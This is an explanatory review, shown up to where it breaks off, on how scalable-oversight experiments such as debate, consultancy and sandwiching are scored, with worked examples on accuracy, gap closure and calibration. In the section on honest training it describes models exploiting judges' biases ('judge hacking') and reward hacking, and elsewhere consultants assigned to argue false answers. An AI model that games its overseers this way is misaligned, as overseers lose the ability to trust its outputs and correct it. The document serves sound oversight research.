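# How progress in scalable oversight is measured

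## What an oversight experiment measures

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that know more, or can do more, than their supervisors. Amodei and colleagues (2016) gave an early definition, restated in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), as the problem of making good use of limited human oversight in training AI models. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) focuses instead on systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand", and most experiments are designed to imitate that situation.

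The problem comes from how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the first model toward outputs that the second one rates highly. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training will produce models that sound truthful whether or not they are.

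Most proposed remedies use AI to help the supervisor, for instance by having two models debate in front of a person, who then decides. According to *Comprehension Audits*, nobody has documented a leading AI company using such a method in production. The evidence therefore comes from experiments, so researchers need a way to score the results.

Progress in scalable oversight is hard to measure. To show that a method leads supervisors to better answers, a researcher has to know which answers were right, but the method matters most where nobody knows. Measurement is easier in other branches of machine learning. For example, people who design model architectures have an agreed metric, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, an essay on this contrast, lists oversight by debate among the research bets that people argue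 about because there is no accepted way to measure them.

### Sandwiching

The usual way around the difficulty is an experimental design called sandwiching, which Cotra proposed in 2021 and Bowman and colleagues turned into a first experiment. Researchers pick a task on which experts know the answers, the judges do not, and the model's ability falls somewhere in between. The judges then try to get reliable answers from the model without the experts' help. In Bowman and colleagues' example, people with no medical training must get sound medical advice from a language model without asking a clinician or opening a medical text. The experts check the results only at the end. In practice, researchers usually replace the experts with a hidden answer key, taking questions from an existing dataset and scoring the judges against its recorded answers.

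Researchers hope that a method that lifts non-experts to expert level would also lift experts beyond it, but no sandwiching experiment can test this extrapolation directly. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) call it a key uncertainty whether people will be able to follow and accurately judge a superhuman system's arguments. Sandwiching experiments also need questions with settled answers that experimenters can withhold from participants. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses research judgments that lack such answers because experts disagree on them, such as how much an experiment on one AI model reveals about the hidden aims of its successor.

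### Four accuracies

The scores in the rest of the subject build on four quantities, each of them a percentage of questions answered correctly.

The unaided baseline is the judge's accuracy without help from the stronger model. Guessing alone yields 50% on a question with two options and 25% on one with four, so the number of options matters when comparing studies. Researchers also measure the baseline in different ways. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave a separate "naive" judge only the question and the possible answers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked each judge for an answer before and after the debate. They also arranged for about half of their judges to start from a mistaken general belief about the topic. This balance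 helps show judges changing their minds in both directions, but it means the baseline doesn't estimate what the public knows.

Assisted accuracy is the judge's accuracy with the model's help. Subtracting the unaided baseline from it gives the accuracy gain, in percentage points.

Another baseline is the model's accuracy alone, which is the score from accepting its answers without a judge. A judge who improves from 60% to 80% has gained a lot, but if the model alone is right 90% of the time, using the judge lowers accuracy by ten points. Such losses are common. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which combinations of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. This baseline is easy to overlook when researchers assign each model an answer to defend, because the experiment doesn't show which answer the model would give without that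 assignment.

The expert ceiling is the accuracy of someone who has the knowledge or the text that the judge lacks. It is rarely 100%, and researchers sometimes take the figure from other work instead of measuring it. Khan and colleagues measured it for their model judges by showing them the full text, but they did not run the same test on people. For human judges, they used the dataset makers' figure of 89% and treated it as a lower bound, since the questions they selected should have been easier for a reader with the text.

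### Protocols

A protocol is the set of rules by which a stronger model helps or tries to persuade the judge. The baseline is direct answering, in which the judge reads the question and picks an option without any protocol.

In debate, two models, often copies of the same one, argue for opposite answers before the judge. Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, arguing that refuting a lie is easier than telling one that survives refutation. A debate runs for several rounds. In some versions the debaters write at the same time, and in others they take turns, so the second can reply to what the first has just written.

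In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer without an opponent while the judge questions it. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a baseline for debate. In their version, the researchers assign the consultant its answer, which is wrong half the time. They meant this assigned consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which a non-expert faces one well-informed and possibly dishonest source. In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it would choose itself. This is closer to ordinary use, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes, because a person typically has one model's answer and must decide whether to accept it.

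What a score means depends on which type of consultancy is used. A judge who believes whatever the consultant argues will be right half the time under assigned consultancy, because the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time. Under open consultancy, where the consultant chooses its answer, the same judge will be as accurate as the model is on its own, which may be very high for a strong model, even though the judge is just as gullible.

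The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts as right. It measures gullibility, which accuracy alone can hide. In one test in *JuryProbe* (2026), a panel of judges with reference texts accepted all 300 correct claims and 42 of 300 corrupted ones, which gave it 93% accuracy but a false acceptance rate of 14%. A judge can get this rate down to zero by rejecting everything, so the rate needs to be read alongside the share of right answers that the judge rejects. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) illustrates its error measures with an overseer that accepts only 1% of wrong recommendations but also rejects 58% of correct ones.

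The false acceptance rate has other names. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) calls it the "false positive rate", while *Beyond Accuracy* calls it the "miss rate" because it treats rejection as the positive result. In a debate with two assigned sides, one right and one wrong, the rate gives no information beyond accuracy, since every mistake is a vote for the false answer. It becomes informative when a single model proposes an answer and the judge can accept or reject it.

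### The QuALITY reading task

Much of the evidence on debate rests on one dataset of reading questions, *QuALITY*. To build it, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired writers to read long texts in full, many of them old science-fiction stories, and to write questions with four possible answers. The texts average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). One set of annotators then answered the questions with unlimited reading time, while another had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more to choose an answer. The hard subset contains the 3,360 questions, out of 6,737, that most of the hurried annotators got wrong and the unhurried ones got right. In a sample from the whole dataset, the majority vote of three new readers was right on 93.5% of all questions and 89.1% of the hard ones.

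Michael and colleagues turned this reading test into an oversight test by hiding the story from the judge. They kept two answers for each question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The debaters read the story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted, which the software verified as genuine. A debater had 750 characters per turn, of which at most 250 could be quotation, so each round revealed no more than about 1.8% of an average story. Judges chose when to stop and lost a few points for each extra round. Without some such limit, the debaters could eventually have quoted the entire story, removing the gap in knowledge that the experiment depends on.

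Fiction suits the purpose because a judge cannot know the answer from general knowledge. In 91% of the debates, the judges' opening estimates were between 45% and 55%, which suggests they had almost no idea of the answer. Khan and colleagues kept the hidden story and the verified quotes but fixed the length at three rounds and 900 words. Bowman and colleagues, also using QuALITY, let participants see the story for five minutes and gave them a chat assistant that had the full text. An unaided baseline on QuALITY can therefore describe someone who has not seen the story or someone who has skimmed it, depending on the study.

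A standing objection to the task is that the judge lacks only a document, whereas people supervising a superhuman system would also lack skill. Kenton and colleagues call the limit artificial for this reason and add tasks in mathematics, logic and other fields where judge and debaters see the same material. Elasky and colleagues sharpen the objection, arguing that when the story is hidden, some of the benefit of debate may come simply from the debaters' quotes. A judge who receives the decisive sentence learns something but may not get better at weighing arguments.

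### Right answers and honest training

If a protocol raises the judge's accuracy, whether that counts as progress depends on what the protocol is for. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) separates two uses. A protocol can check a finished model to catch its false answers. It can also supply the feedback in training, where the judge's verdicts need to make honesty the model's best strategy.

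An invented example shows how much these can differ. A model answers 100 two-option questions and gets 90 right. Two judges, who would each get 60 right unaided, hear the model argue for its answer and either accept it or pick the other option. One judge accepts every answer. The other checks the arguments imperfectly, accepting 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones.

| | Trusting judge | Checking judge |
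|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 90 of 90 | 72 of 90 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Assisted accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| Chance of reward for a right answer | 100% | 80% |
| Chance of reward for a wrong answer | 100% | 20% |

The trusting judge is ten points more accurate, so a user who only wants answers from this particular model should prefer to trust it. But if the judge's acceptance is the reward in training, the model earns full reward under the trusting judge whatever it argues, so the verdicts don't favor the truth. If false answers are easier to produce, training can drift toward them while the judge keeps approving every one. Under the checking judge, arguing for a false answer reduces the expected reward by three quarters. (A later section covers the agent score difference, a measure built on this difference.) Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues make the same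 argument with a protocol they call OpenTrust, in which the judge always believes a model that is free to choose its answer. Since current models mostly answer truthfully, OpenTrust would score very well on judge accuracy even though it involves no oversight.

The two kinds of error also affect training differently. Rejecting a right answer withholds a reward the model should have received, whereas accepting a wrong one, as Elasky and colleagues note, teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable.

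Even the checking judge's 20% may not hold after training, because it is an average over the mistakes the model makes now, before it has been trained on the judge's verdicts. Such training rewards falsehoods that the judge misses, so it can teach the model to exploit the judge's biases. Carro and colleagues call this "judge hacking", and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) documents it in a model trained on a weaker model's verdicts.

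Most published scores come from experiments without any such training. Kenton and colleagues, for example, prompted existing models to debate, measured the judges' accuracy, and described the result as a proxy for how useful the protocol would be as a training signal. The models they told to defend wrong answers had already been trained to be honest, which may have made them weaker opponents than a model trained to win debates.

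## Human judges: accuracy gains and the share of the expert gap closed

In the first sandwiching experiment, which did not involve debate, Bowman and colleagues gave people a chat assistant built on a 52-billion-parameter language model and let them question it however they liked. One group answered questions from MMLU, a benchmark drawn largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The other answered questions from QuALITY, with the story in front of them and five minutes per question. Every question had four options. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, hired five participants for each task, and each answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it.

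On MMLU, participants scored 57.2% alone and 75.4% with the assistant. The model alone also scored 57.2% when asked each question directly. It reached 65.6% when it wrote out its reasoning 20 times and gave the answer from the version that a second model, trained on human ratings, scored highest. On QuALITY, participants went from 48.6% to 76.8%, while the model scored 59.2% when asked directly and 66.9% with the more elaborate method. People working with the assistant beat the best model result by about 10 points on both tasks. If Bowman and colleagues had only asked the model directly, the margin would have been about 18 points, so the model-alone baseline depends on how hard researchers try to get good answers out of the model.

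These averages exclude one participant from each group who did far better alone than the other four (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY) and also beat the model. Bowman and colleagues dropped these two because sandwiching needs judges who know less than the model does. That is a fair reason, but dropping them lowers the baseline. With them included, the unaided averages would have been about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY. The participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which a real overseer would not, although their assisted accuracy barely improved from the first half of the work to the second.

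Researchers disagree about how the participants achieved their gain. Participants reported cross-examining the assistant, for example by asking about each option separately and restarting the conversation in between. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalyzed the MMLU data and found that people were less likely to answer correctly when they went beyond a single exchange with the model. They suspect that part of the gain came from a simpler strategy, in which participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise took the model's. If the person and the model know different things, this strategy will beat either one alone, even if the person can't spot any of the model's mistakes. The advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person knows. People may also have talked longer about the harder questions, which could also explain the correlation.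 Recchia and colleagues accept that their account doesn't explain the gain on QuALITY, where participants could check the assistant's claims against the story.

### Debates about a story

Early results for debate with human judges were poor. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to read QuALITY stories and argue in up to 500 characters for either the correct answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument came with one to three passages from the story. The judges, 194 crowd workers, had 90 seconds per question and could look at the story. They rotated through three conditions: the story alone, the story with the passages, and the story with the passages and arguments. They did worst with the story alone and best with the passages but no arguments.

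One possible reason was that the two sides never answered each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They also extended the time limit to five minutes and kept only the better half of their 32 recruits as judges. After reading the full exchange, the judges were right on 72.2% of questions, wrong on 20.7%, and abstained on the rest. With only the passages, they were right on 74.8% and wrong on 17.5%. The difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers rewarded abstention more heavily, judges in both conditions were wrong about 13% to 14% of the time.

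Both null results depend on a demanding baseline, in which judges saw the passages that the two sides had picked out but not their arguments. The experiments therefore measure only what the arguments add to the passages. If the first experiment had compared judges who had both the passages and the arguments with judges who had only the story, it would have recorded a gain for debate, because the passages helped.

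In the hidden-story experiment by Michael and colleagues, 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates between people and in 74% of 96 sessions with a human consultant who had been assigned an answer. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of assigned consultancy sessions, a difference too small to count as evidence either way. GPT-4 was a weak debater that quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did and often repeated its quotes.

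The 10-point advantage for debate therefore applies to skilled human debaters. It is also less certain because the researchers did not assign sessions to the four conditions at random. They started collecting debates in February 2023, then added consultancy in June and GPT-4 in July, while the pool of participants changed.

Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo debaters, generating 16 candidates for each argument and keeping the one that a preference model rated most persuasive. They selected 21 judges from 30 recruits based on agreement between judges and the quality of their explanations, not correctness, so that selection didn't rely on the answer key. The final test produced 953 judgments. Judges were right 60% of the time unaided, 78% with assigned consultancy and 88% with debate. The stronger debaters may explain why debate beat consultancy here and not in Michael and colleagues' GPT-4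 sessions, but the studies also differ in their judges, length limits and questions.

### Dividing the gain by the gap

A gain of 28 points is worth more if only 30 points were available than if 50 were. The share of gap closed takes this into account:

share of gap closed = (assisted accuracy − unaided baseline) ÷ (expert ceiling − unaided baseline)

A share of 0 means that the protocol added nothing, and a share of 1 means that the judge did as well as an expert. Equal gains in accuracy can be different shares of the gap. In Khan and colleagues' results, debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88% and of model judges from 48% to 76%, a gain of 28 points in both cases. The ceiling for people was 89%, so their share is 28 ÷ 29, or about 0.97. The measured ceiling for models was 92.5%, so their share is about 0.62 (using the unrounded 75.6% for assisted accuracy).

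The figure for people rests on the borrowed 89%, which is only a lower bound, and the share falls quickly as the ceiling rises:

| Expert ceiling | Share closed, human judges | Share closed, model judges |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| 92.5% | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.53 |

Under any common ceiling, human judges close a larger share of the gap than models do, because they started higher and gained the same amount. But the claim that debate brings people to expert level holds only if the ceiling is 89%. The human share is also more sensitive to the choice of ceiling. Near the ceilings in use, raising the ceiling by one percentage point lowers the human share by about 0.03 and the model share by about 0.01, because the human gap is smaller. If the human judges had scored 91%, their share would have been 1.07, which would only have shown that the ceiling was too low.

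Comparisons between studies have the same problem. Michael and colleagues chose their questions from the same dataset with a similar filter but estimated a ceiling of about 92.5%. They asked the debaters, who had read the stories, whether each official answer was correct, and counted arguable ones as half right. They did not measure unaided accuracy, but the judges' initial estimates were so close to even that chance is a natural baseline. Debate between people then closed (84 − 50) ÷ (92.5 − 50), or 0.80, of the gap, and human consultancy closed 0.56. Khan and colleagues' 0.97 falls to 0.89 when calculated with the same 50% baseline and 92.5% ceiling, which removes about half of the difference between 0.97 and 0.80.

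The share of the gap closed also depends on whether the ceiling and the assisted score describe the same kind of judge. Bowman and colleagues' QuALITY participants closed 0.63 of the gap, but their assisted score of 76.8% is an average over individuals, while the 93.5% ceiling comes from a majority vote of readers with unlimited time. A confidence-weighted vote of the four participants scored 50.0% unaided and 86.0% with the assistant, which raises the share to 0.83. On MMLU, the individual share is 0.55, measured against a 90% ceiling that is an estimate of what a committee of experts would score.

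### Judges who start with an opinion

Judges have no prior opinion to defend about a story they haven't read, but many people have opinions about COVID-19, the topic of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). Rahman, Issaka and colleagues selected 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics from 650 candidates. These judges assessed claims from a dataset whose makers had checked each claim against journal articles. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, with sources to cite, and the judges could ask questions over three rounds.

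Over 448 sessions with each protocol, debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while assigned consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The paper emphasizes debate's resulting 10-point advantage in final accuracy, and describes the benefit as larger for judges with mainstream views (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7). Measured as accuracy gains, however, debate helped both groups almost equally, by 6.9 points for mainstream judges and 7.0 for sceptics. Consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy by 7.5 points and raised sceptics' by 5.0, so much of the 15.2-point advantage reflects how badly mainstream judges did with a consultant.

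Debate raised these judges' accuracy far less than it raised that of the readers in Khan and colleagues' study. If the ceiling for the COVID-19 claims was 100%, debate closed about 0.19 of the gap. This may be partly because a verified quotation from a story is often enough to answer a question about it, while a citation to one study may not settle a question about a virus.

In 2026, Carro and colleagues found a larger gain with newer debaters and less familiar topics. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among judges who read one of these debates, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who had a session with a consultant.

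The gain of 16 points is more than twice Rahman and colleagues' 7, but it started from below chance because the researchers had arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a mistaken belief. Judges who gave up their initial beliefs and guessed at random would be expected to reach 50%, a gain of almost 9 points, without learning anything from the arguments. The final 57.6% is less than 8 points above chance. Giving up a false belief is a real benefit, and the study set out to measure it, but it is different from identifying the right answer. When other judges read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a related claim, 58.4% were right, which was not significantly above chance.

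### Beating the model alone

All these gains are measured against the unaided judge. Beating the model alone is a separate and often harder test. In the meta-analysis mentioned earlier, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), human-AI combinations performed on average 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two partners alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combinations outperformed both partners when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

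Oversight research concerns cases where the AI is better, so the second pattern is the relevant one. But the evidence for it is mixed. Recchia and colleagues report that the review found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023. The review also found gains in content-creation tasks and losses in decision-making tasks, and judging an answer is a decision.

In an oversight experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 online participants each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, talked to a GPT-3.5 chatbot and answered again. They knew that the chatbot was usually but not always right. The researchers chose the questions so that its direct answers were right on exactly three of the four. Participants' accuracy rose 16 points, from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored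 significantly higher, 75%, by accepting the chatbot's direct answer each time. Half of them had also read an argument for each option before the conversation. This half scored 73% after the conversation and the rest scored 69%, and only the 69% was significantly below the chatbot's score.

A little algebra shows why this test gets harder as models improve. Suppose that a model is right with probability *p* on two-option questions, and that a judge who rejects its answer picks the other one. Each wrong answer that the judge rejects adds a correct result, and each right answer that the judge rejects loses one. The judge improves on the model only if

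(rate of rejecting wrong answers) ÷ (rate of rejecting right answers) > *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

To improve on a model that is right 75% of the time, the judge must reject wrong answers at more than three times the rate of right ones. At 90% accuracy the ratio must exceed nine, and at 99% it must exceed 99. The checking judge in the earlier invented example had a ratio of four with a model that was 90% accurate, so its checking lowered accuracy even though it was far better than chance.

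Bowman and colleagues' participants passed the test in 2022, but on MMLU the model they used, with plain prompting, did no better than they did alone. Going by Vaccaro and colleagues' results, we would expect a gain in that situation, or at least no loss. The QuALITY result is more impressive because the model was clearly better than the unaided participants, and with its help they still outperformed it.

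The closest figure to a model-alone score for Khan and colleagues' debates is 92.5%, the accuracy of a model judge that could read the story. Human judges with debate reached 88% on a different sample of similar questions, so asking a model with the text would probably have been more accurate than holding the debate. The gap is much wider in Carro and colleagues' experiment. Five commercial models, which the researchers considered weaker than the debater, were right on about 85% to 93% of judgments before seeing any debate and without instructions to hold a mistaken belief. People who had read a debate were right on 57.6%.

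| Study and protocol | Gain over unaided judge (points) | Difference from model alone (points) | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, chat, MMLU | +18 | +10 | 0.55 |
| Bowman and colleagues, chat, QuALITY | +28 | +10 | 0.63 |
| Khan and colleagues, debate | +28 | about −4 | 0.70 to 0.97 |
| Recchia and colleagues, chat | +16 | −4 | 0.36 if ceiling is 100% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | +16 | −27 or worse | 0.28 if ceiling is 100% |

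Khan and colleagues' debates closed the largest share of the expert gap, but the judges' accuracy was still lower than that of the model alone. This can happen because the human expert accuracy used as the ceiling, 89%, was borrowed from elsewhere and is lower than the score of a model that can read the text.

A protocol can be useful even if it fails to beat the model. The checking judge in the invented example also lowered accuracy, but it gave the model a reason to be truthful. Still, the failure means that these accuracy figures do not support putting a human judge between an honest model and its users.

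### What a judgment costs

A protocol also has to use little human attention, since the supply of attention is what limits oversight. Studies report this effort in different units, so they are hard to compare with each other, but a few comparisons within studies are informative. In the one-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues, judges were most accurate and also fastest when they saw passages without arguments. Their median time was 54 seconds, compared with 57 when arguments were added and 69 with the story alone.

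Michael and colleagues' human debates were more accurate than their human consultancies and also shorter. They averaged 2.7 rounds instead of 4.0, were 68% as long and revealed 3.5% of the story instead of 5.8%. Debate's lead therefore grows when length is taken into account. The researchers scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability placed on the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. A judge who declares both answers equally likely and stops at once scores −1. Human debate averaged −0.89, human consultancy −1.24, GPT-4 debate −1.20 and GPT-4 consultancy −1.16. Judges in the last three conditions were right 74% to 80% of the time, but on average they scored worse than a judge who began undecided and stopped at once. The length penalty accounts for only about 0.2 of the points they lost, and most of the rest comes from confident mistakes, which a logarithmic score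 penalizes heavily.

Khan and colleagues applied the same 900-word cap to debates and consultancies, so longer transcripts don't explain their 10-point difference. They also compared ordinary debates with interactive ones, where the judge could comment and ask questions after each round. Accuracy was identical, which favors the ordinary version, where the judge only reads a finished transcript.

Using several judges per question improves accuracy but takes more labor, which the headline figures don't reflect. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, a vote among four assisted participants added 9 points on QuALITY but fewer than 3 on MMLU, for four times the labor. Four people voting on MMLU without an assistant scored 66.0%, about the same as the best model result, so extra people alone could provide almost half of the assistant's 18-point benefit. Carro and colleagues found that the accuracy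 of a vote weighted by the judges' confidence rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, their best result with people. Having judges discuss the debate for three to ten minutes did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

The most expensive judgments came from a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, who paid 106 freelancers $17.50 per question to read GPT-4's answer and reasoning and spend about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Final accuracy was 73% for the group with the list and 74% for the group without it, while GPT-4's answers, accepted without any research, were right 75% of the time.

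## Human judges: confidence and the two kinds of error

A lucky guess counts as much towards accuracy as a well-founded verdict. An overseer who can tell the two apart can send the doubtful cases to an expert, so many studies ask judges for their confidence as well as their answer. Calibration is how closely this confidence matches how often the judge is right. A perfectly calibrated judge is correct on 70% of the answers they give with 70% confidence.

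### Scoring stated confidence

Suppose a judge answers five two-option questions and states a confidence in each choice:

| Confidence in chosen answer | Result | Squared error | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | right | 0.16 | −0.74 |
| 60% | wrong | 0.36 | −1.32 |
| 80% | right | 0.04 | −0.32 |
| 80% | right | 0.04 | −0.32 |
| 95% | wrong | 0.90 | −4.32 |

The squared error is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). The Brier score is the average of these errors, and lower is better. This judge got three of the five answers right but scored 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by expressing complete uncertainty, or 50%, every time.

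The logarithmic score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability placed on the correct answer, so higher is better. The average of −1.40 is again worse than the undecided judge's −1. The last answer accounts for most of the penalty under both rules, but the logarithmic score penalizes near-certainty in a wrong answer more heavily. If the judge had said 99% instead of 95%, the squared error would have risen from 0.90 to 0.98, while the logarithmic score would have dropped from −4.32 to −6.64. Both are proper scoring rules, which means that judges get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Michael and colleagues ranked their judges by the logarithmic rule for this reason.

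Neither score measures calibration alone. Researchers use the expected calibration error for that. They group the answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. In the example, the gap is 10 points at 60% confidence, 20 points at 80% and 95 points at 95%, which gives an error of 0.31. Five answers are far too few for this measure, because adding one correct answer at 95% confidence would cut the largest gap from 95 points to 45.

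### What the judges' confidence was worth

In the hidden-story experiment by Michael and colleagues, the judges' final verdicts had a calibration error of 0.11 in debates between people and 0.17 in consultancies with a human consultant. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the error was 0.16 in debate and 0.17 in consultancy.

Some of this error is noise, because chance deviations in either direction within each group count as miscalibration. A perfectly calibrated judge who spread their answers evenly over five confidence groups would still have an error of about 0.07 by chance over the 96 human consultancies, and about 0.06 over the 154 human debates. The difference in sample size therefore explains little of debate's advantage, though noise could account for a good part of the 0.11.

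Michael and colleagues plotted judges' accuracy against their confidence, using estimates from every round. Below 90% confidence, judges were underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies. Above 90%, they were overconfident in all four conditions. When judges ended a human debate with at least 95% confidence, they were right 88% of the time, only four percentage points more often than in human debates overall. An overseer who accepted these verdicts without further checks would accept a wrong answer in about one case in eight.

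Debates between GPT-4 debaters had the lowest calibration error in this pooled data, but many of the estimates in those debates were between 50% and 60%, a range where judges were better calibrated anyway. Low calibration error alone doesn't make a judge useful as an overseer, because a judge who has learned nothing and gives a probability of 50% is also well calibrated.

Selective accuracy is a more practical measure. Researchers discard judgments below a confidence threshold, then report the accuracy of the rest and the share they kept. Both numbers are necessary, since a judge could score 100% if only one easy question were kept. When judges in Khan and colleagues' study read finished debate transcripts, a 75% confidence threshold kept 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of those.

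Their accuracy on all the debates was 88%, so they must have been right on about 77% of the questions that the threshold removed. In every 100 verdicts, 35 fell below the threshold, and those 35 included about eight of the 12 mistakes. If an expert could review those 35 cases, the overseer could correct two-thirds of the mistakes. Khan and colleagues found that debate was more accurate than consultancy at every threshold. When they pooled several judges' verdicts on the same question and weighted the votes by confidence, debate accuracy rose to between 95% and 98%.

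These judges were also underconfident, because they were right on 77% of the questions where they had put their chances below 75%. Khan and colleagues found underconfidence in debates generally, whereas Michael and colleagues' judges were overconfident near the top of the scale. The scales may explain part of the disagreement. Khan and colleagues' scale stopped at 95%, so a judge who always chose the maximum and was always right would appear five points underconfident. Judges also couldn't claim near-certainty on it. When GPT-4-Turbo judged the same transcripts, it was overconfident under every protocol.

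### Does a lower Brier score mean better calibration?

Khan and colleagues report that human judges had lower Brier scores in debate than in consultancy, and take this as a sign of better calibration. But the Brier score also depends on accuracy. Judges who always stated their own accuracy rate as their confidence would be perfectly calibrated. At 88% accuracy, the figure for debate, they would score 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.106. At 78%, the figure for consultancy, they would score about 0.172. The difference in accuracy alone would therefore make the debate score much lower.

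A standard identity separates the parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy within each confidence group. Despite the name, lower is better, and 0 means perfect calibration. Resolution measures how far accuracy in the groups spreads around the overall accuracy. It is high when the judge's confidence separates answers that are likely to be right from the rest. Uncertainty is the share of right answers multiplied by the share of wrong ones. For the five answers in the earlier table, reliability is 0.20, resolution is 0.14 and uncertainty is 0.24, so the score is 0.20 − 0.14 + 0.24 = 0.30.

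The three judges below each state the same confidence every time, so their resolution is zero:

| Accuracy | Stated confidence | Reliability | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 88% | 0 | 0.106 | 0.106 |
| 78% | 78% | 0 | 0.172 | 0.172 |
| 88% | 75% | 0.017 | 0.106 | 0.123 |

The judge in the last row is underconfident by 13 points but still has a lower (better) Brier score than the perfectly calibrated judge with 78% accuracy, so a lower score does not always mean better calibration.

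Which part of the Brier score reflects a judge's accuracy depends on what the probabilities refer to. If we score the probability that a judge gives to option A, and A is right half the time, uncertainty is 0.25 for every judge. The more accurate of the two calibrated judges then has higher resolution (0.144, compared with 0.078 for the other). Reliability is zero for both judges whichever probability we score.

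Khan and colleagues may well be right that debate improved calibration, but the evidence has to come from their calibration plots, which show the gap between confidence and accuracy directly. The plots also show whether judges were overconfident or underconfident, which the calibration error and the reliability term do not. This matters for oversight because underconfident judges waste expert time on verdicts that were right, while overconfident judges let mistakes through.

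The same test applies to the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, who also use Brier scores to assess calibration. Debate improved their judges' score from 0.272 to 0.231, but it also raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. The rise in accuracy alone would lower the uncertainty term by 0.023, so it could account for more than half of the improvement.

Consultancy worsened the Brier score from 0.266 to 0.335, and the drop in accuracy of only 1.4 points explains almost none of that change. The final score is 0.095 above the uncertainty term for 60% accuracy. Resolution can only lower a Brier score, so reliability must be at least 0.095, which corresponds to a typical gap of 31 points or more between confidence and accuracy. The plots confirm that these judges were badly overconfident when they claimed to be sure. They would have scored better by answering 50% to every question, even though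 accuracy alone would suggest that the consultant had done them little harm.

### Leaning on a model that is usually right

Trusting the assigned consultant hurt judges' scores in Rahman and colleagues' study, but a judge who trusts a model too much can still score well if the model is usually right. Recchia and colleagues designed their experiments around this problem. They were concerned about automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct, and confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes.

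In the first experiment, each of the 192 participants saw four questions, and the chatbot's direct answer was wrong on one of them. On that question, 72 participants still ended up with the right answer. The false acceptance rate was therefore about 62%, if we count undecided participants as mistaken. Overall accuracy was 71%, so participants must have accepted about 82% of the chatbot's right answers. This means they rejected wrong answers only about twice as often as right ones. To be more accurate than the chatbot, they would have had to reject wrong answers more than three times as often as right ones.

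Even the 72 successes overstate the participants' ability to catch mistakes. Recchia and colleagues read the conversations and found that in 20 of them the chatbot had switched to arguing for the correct answer. In another 12, participants had entered the opposite of what they meant, broken the rules, known the answer already or learned nothing useful. That leaves 40 cases, about a fifth of all cases, in which participants got the chatbot to contradict itself or worked out the answer by questioning it. The researchers doubt that looking for contradictions would work against a competent deceiver or a model that is mistaken but self-consistent.

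Half of the participants had read an argument for each option before the conversation. Whether this helped depends on the score:
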